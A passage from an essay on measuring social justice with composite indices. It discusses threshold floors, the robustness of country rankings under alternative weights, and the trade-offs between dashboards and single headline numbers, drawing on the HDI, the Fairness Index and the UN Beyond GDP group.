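A more direct method is to set a floor for every indicator and call a system just only if it reaches all of them. With floors of 0.5, A is just and B and C are not. But A has the lowest average of the three, so ranking by average would make C more just than A, which makes no sense if A is just and C is unjust. Anyone who uses floors this way must therefore rank every system that reaches them all above every system that does not, and use the average only within each group. A veto can have the same effect on the ranking, but here the ranking changes because the floors define what it is to be just.

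The hard part is deciding where to set the floors. In *How do you measure fairness?*, Will Snell, chief executive of the Fairness Foundation, a British organisation, quotes the academic Ben Baumberg Geiger. Geiger thinks that to convince people that an unfairness demands action, one must show that inequalities "violate the threshold of what is acceptable", and that most statistical coefficients don't show this. Statisticians can measure a seven-year gap in life expectancy between rich and poor, but someone has to argue that a gap of three years would be acceptable but seven is not.

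If the floor were set from the data, for example at the median country's score, about half of all countries would fall below it, however well or badly they treated people. "Just" would then be a relative term again, like "tall", because it would depend on how a country compared with others.

Floors may also need to depend on what a country can afford. *Counting What Counts* (2026), the report of the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, recognises the "progressive realization" approach to human rights, which takes a government's resources into account in judging whether it has met its obligations. A poor country without a hospital in every district may not be wronging its citizens, whereas a rich one might be. But a floor that falls with national income no longer marks a level everybody needs. One solution is to keep the floor fixed and judge separately whether the government is to blame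 for missing it.

A floor can also apply to each person instead of to a national figure, so that a society meets it only if everyone has enough. Estlund notes that degrees of sufficiency are much harder to define. Counting the people who have enough does not work for populations of different sizes. Using their share of the population solves that problem but ignores how far everyone else is from having enough. So floors can separate just systems from unjust ones, but ranking the unjust ones requires another standard.

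The more floors there are, the more likely it is that errors in the data will make a country that reaches all of them look unjust. Suppose a country reaches every floor, but each indicator has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a shortfall. The chance of wrongly calling the country unjust is 19 per cent with four indicators, 54 per cent with 15 and 80 per cent with 31. The builder of a measure can reduce this risk by requiring clear evidence of a shortfall, but the measure will then miss some real shortfalls.

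A country that reaches every floor may still be unjust in a way that no indicator covers. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says that violations such as torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and wants qualitative monitoring and institutional safeguards as well. It is more reasonable to treat floors as necessary for justice than as a complete test of it.

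### Does the comparison survive other weights?

A combined score is better suited to showing that one system is more just than another, but even this may depend on the weights. For example, B scores higher than A only if political voice carries less than 40 per cent of the total weight, with the other three indicators sharing the rest equally.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, turn this kind of check into a general test. They mix the builder's weights with every other possible set of weights:

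tested weights = (1 − ε) × builder's weights + ε × any weights

If ε is 0, the test allows only the builder's weights, and if it is 1, it allows all weights. The robustness of a comparison is the largest ε at which none of the tested weights reverse it. The least favourable weights put the whole of the free share, ε, on the indicator where the leading system trails by the most. This gives

robustness = d / (d + m)

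where d is the leading system's lead with the builder's weights and m is the most by which it trails on any indicator. B leads A by 0.10 but trails by 0.40 on political voice, so the robustness is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20 per cent. At that point the weight of political voice can be as high as 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.40, the same limit as before. C's lead over A has a robustness of 25 per cent.

If the leading system scores at least as high as the other on every indicator, it dominates the other and the robustness is 100 per cent. A fully robust comparison also holds under any rescaling that preserves the order of values on each indicator, so it does not depend on the exact goalposts.

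Foster and colleagues applied the test to the 2004 data for the HDI, which was then still an unweighted average.

| Comparison | Lead | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 27.9% |
| Norway over Iceland | 0.005 | 19.5% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 14.3% |
| Switzerland over the Netherlands | Less than 0.001 | 0.6% |

Australia's lead over Sweden is the same size as Ireland's lead over Canada, but Australia is ahead of Sweden on all three dimensions. Canada is ahead of Ireland on health, and would overtake it if the weight of health rose from 0.33 to about 0.43 and the other two dimensions shared the rest. A reader who saw only the scores could not tell that Australia's lead is much more secure than Ireland's.

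Across all 177 countries, 69.7 per cent of the pairs of countries were fully robust, and about 92 per cent had a robustness of at least 25 per cent. Among the top ten countries, whose scores are very close, only four of the 45 pairs were fully robust. The index was thus much more reliable for separating countries with very different levels of development than for ranking those at the top.

In an earlier version of the work, with the same title, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found far lower shares of fully robust pairs for an index of economic freedom and three versions of the Environmental Performance Index.

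| Index | Components | Fully robust pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 47.4% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 6 | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 10 | 1.5% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% |

Each country gets the same score in all three versions of the environmental index, which differ only in how far they group the variables. Grouping makes the ranking look more robust because the test no longer varies the weights inside each group. Someone building an index could group variables for this reason, so the test should use the separate indicators wherever possible.

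Strong correlation between indicators also makes comparisons more robust. A high share of robust pairs may therefore mean that the choice of weights hardly matters, or that the index contains several versions of the same indicator.

### Which other weights?

Testing every possible set of weights seems too strict, because some sets give one indicator all of the weight. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, object that such weights defeat the purpose of using several indicators. They also think it is hard to choose ε, the degree of confidence placed in the builder's weights. They propose first agreeing on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for an indicator, then testing the comparison with every set of weights within those limits.

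In the example, suppose people agree that every weight should be between 0.15 and 0.35. The least favourable weights for B are 0.35 for both political voice and equal treatment in court, and 0.15 for each of the others. B still scores 0.62, so it stays ahead of A. If the upper limit is 0.40, political voice can have a weight of 0.40 and equal treatment 0.30, and B's score falls to 0.59. Whether the comparison is robust therefore depends on a small change in the acceptable range of weights.

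Seth and McGillivray used their method to check whether countries had really improved on the HDI over time. In an earlier version with the same title, they found that more than two thirds of the improvements between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the alternative weights they selected (Seth and McGillivray 2016). This result is much less reassuring than the one for differences between countries, perhaps because a country usually changes less over a few years than it differs from most other countries.

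The same approach can cover whole rankings. In *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, Permanyer (2012) defines a distance between rankings and uses it to study how quickly they diverge as the set of acceptable weights grows. A range of ranks is easier for most readers to understand than this distance.

| Acceptable weights | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|
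| Exactly 0.25 each | 3 | Joint 1 | Joint 1 |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.15 to 0.40 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Any | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

With weights from 0.15 to 0.40, C always ranks ahead of A, but B can take any place. Publishing these ranges would give readers a better idea of what the figures support than reporting a tie for first place. In the Social Justice Index, a range would show that Hungary and Estonia can change places while the Nordic countries stay at the top. Builders can also vary the normalisation, the formula and the list of indicators, usually by recalculating the index many times with randomly chosen options.

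These tests concern only how the systems rank. A system that scores 0.3 on every indicator ranks above one that scores 0.2 on every indicator, whatever the weights, but both may be gravely unjust.

### Leaving the indicators uncombined

If the ranges are wide, it may seem more honest to publish the indicators without combining them. The Fairness Foundation's *Fairness Index* does this for the United Kingdom. It has fifteen headline indicators, three under each of what the foundation calls the five "fair necessities", but despite its name it has no overall number.

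| Heading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Fair essentials | Wealth shares of the richest and poorest fifths; poverty; people who cannot afford an acceptable standard of living |
| Fair opportunities | Gaps between disadvantaged and other pupils in exam results, university entry and later high earnings |
| Fair rewards | Executive pay; pay gaps by gender, ethnicity and disability; low pay |
| Fair exchange | Income tax; council tax; enforcement against tax fraud compared with benefits fraud |
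| Fair treatment | Gap in healthy life expectancy; poor housing; gap in carbon emissions |

Snell explains that the index neither ranks the UK against other countries nor scores how far the country has achieved the five necessities. The foundation uses the figures as evidence for arguments about why particular inequalities are unfair, and publishes them alongside personal stories, opinion polls and proposed solutions. A combined score would add little for that purpose, because a campaigner who wants to change council tax needs the figures on council tax.

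A commentary on the Fairness Foundation's website praises the foundation for not distilling fairness into one number. It cites Torsten Bell, then head of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, who warned that averages can hide important trends. For example, rising home ownership overall had masked a crisis among younger people. This is a good argument for breaking figures down by age or income, but it applies to a dashboard too, because the national rate of home ownership would hide the same trend even if it were shown beside fourteen other indicators.

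Leaving out the overall number does not fix gaps in coverage either. Snell says that democracy, justice and social security have no headline indicators because the foundation could not find suitable ones. Its headline figures therefore omit political voice and equal treatment in court, which make up half of the invented example. On these figures alone, country B might look fair.

### The United Nations and its missing headline number

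The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the Secretary-General appointed in 2025, also published a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 cover current well-being, six cover equity and inclusion, and six cover sustainability and resilience. The Group's members failed to agree on a combined index "despite extensive deliberations", but they did not reject the idea. They recommended that others develop a small number of headline indicators to go with the dashboard.

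The Group says a dashboard helps a government find its strengths and weaknesses but cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. It adds that combining the indicators would make the trade-offs explicit, but that there is no universally agreed method and different assumptions can lead to very different results. The Group calls equal weights, which the HDI uses, transparent and easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary".

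It offers two illustrations of a headline number. The first adjusts household income per person up or down according to how the country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. For example, a builder could multiply income by (1 − G) / (1 − R), where G is the country's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, and R is the reference level. If R is 0.40, an income of $20,000 becomes $18,000 in a country with a Gini coefficient of 0.46 and $22,000 in one with 0.34. The second illustration then reduces this adjusted income if health, environmental quality or another dimension falls below a benchmark. The Group would like to base the size of these reductions on people's preferences, but for most dimensions nobody has yet estimated those preferences.

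Both options start from income and correct it for everything else. This makes the result easy to compare with GDP, but it gives income a special role, which someone who considers political rights equally fundamental could reasonably reject.

Governments have not settled the matter either. The United Nations (2026) reports that some contributors to the paper it circulated in September want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single composite index. In November it announced further consultations, which are to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

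### Weights that nobody publishes

The main objection to dashboards is that people will weight the indicators anyway. Someone who counts how many of the UN's 31 indicators have improved gives 45 per cent of the weight to current well-being and 3 per cent to peace, which has only one indicator. Journalists may report only the figures that have changed most. Snell expects the Fairness Index's own analysis to focus in future years on the indicators that have changed the most or are otherwise noteworthy. Although this is sensible editing, a serious injustice that doesn't change from year to year could receive little attention.

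A dashboard may even leave readers relying on a single indicator. People whom the UN group consulted warned that too much complexity could reinforce GDP as the default benchmark. Many readers will keep using a familiar number if the alternative is 31 unfamiliar ones.

Officials also reveal weights when they spend money. Suppose a government can use the same sum to raise either equal treatment in court by 0.05, through legal aid, or material security by 0.02, through higher benefits. If it chooses benefits and these are the only effects that matter to it, it must value each unit of material security at least two and a half times as much as a unit of equal treatment. Without a published formula, even the officials may not notice that they have weighted the two this way.

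A defender of dashboards can reply that people disagree about justice, so they should be free to weigh the indicators for themselves. This is a good argument for readers, who lose nothing by having their own view of what matters most, but a weaker one for officials, who impose their weights on everyone else and should be able to state and defend them.

The need to choose between policies is a less convincing argument for ranking whole countries, because governments don't have to choose between countries. A government choosing between legal aid and benefits needs to compare only the policies available to it, and it can do that with weights for the few indicators they affect.
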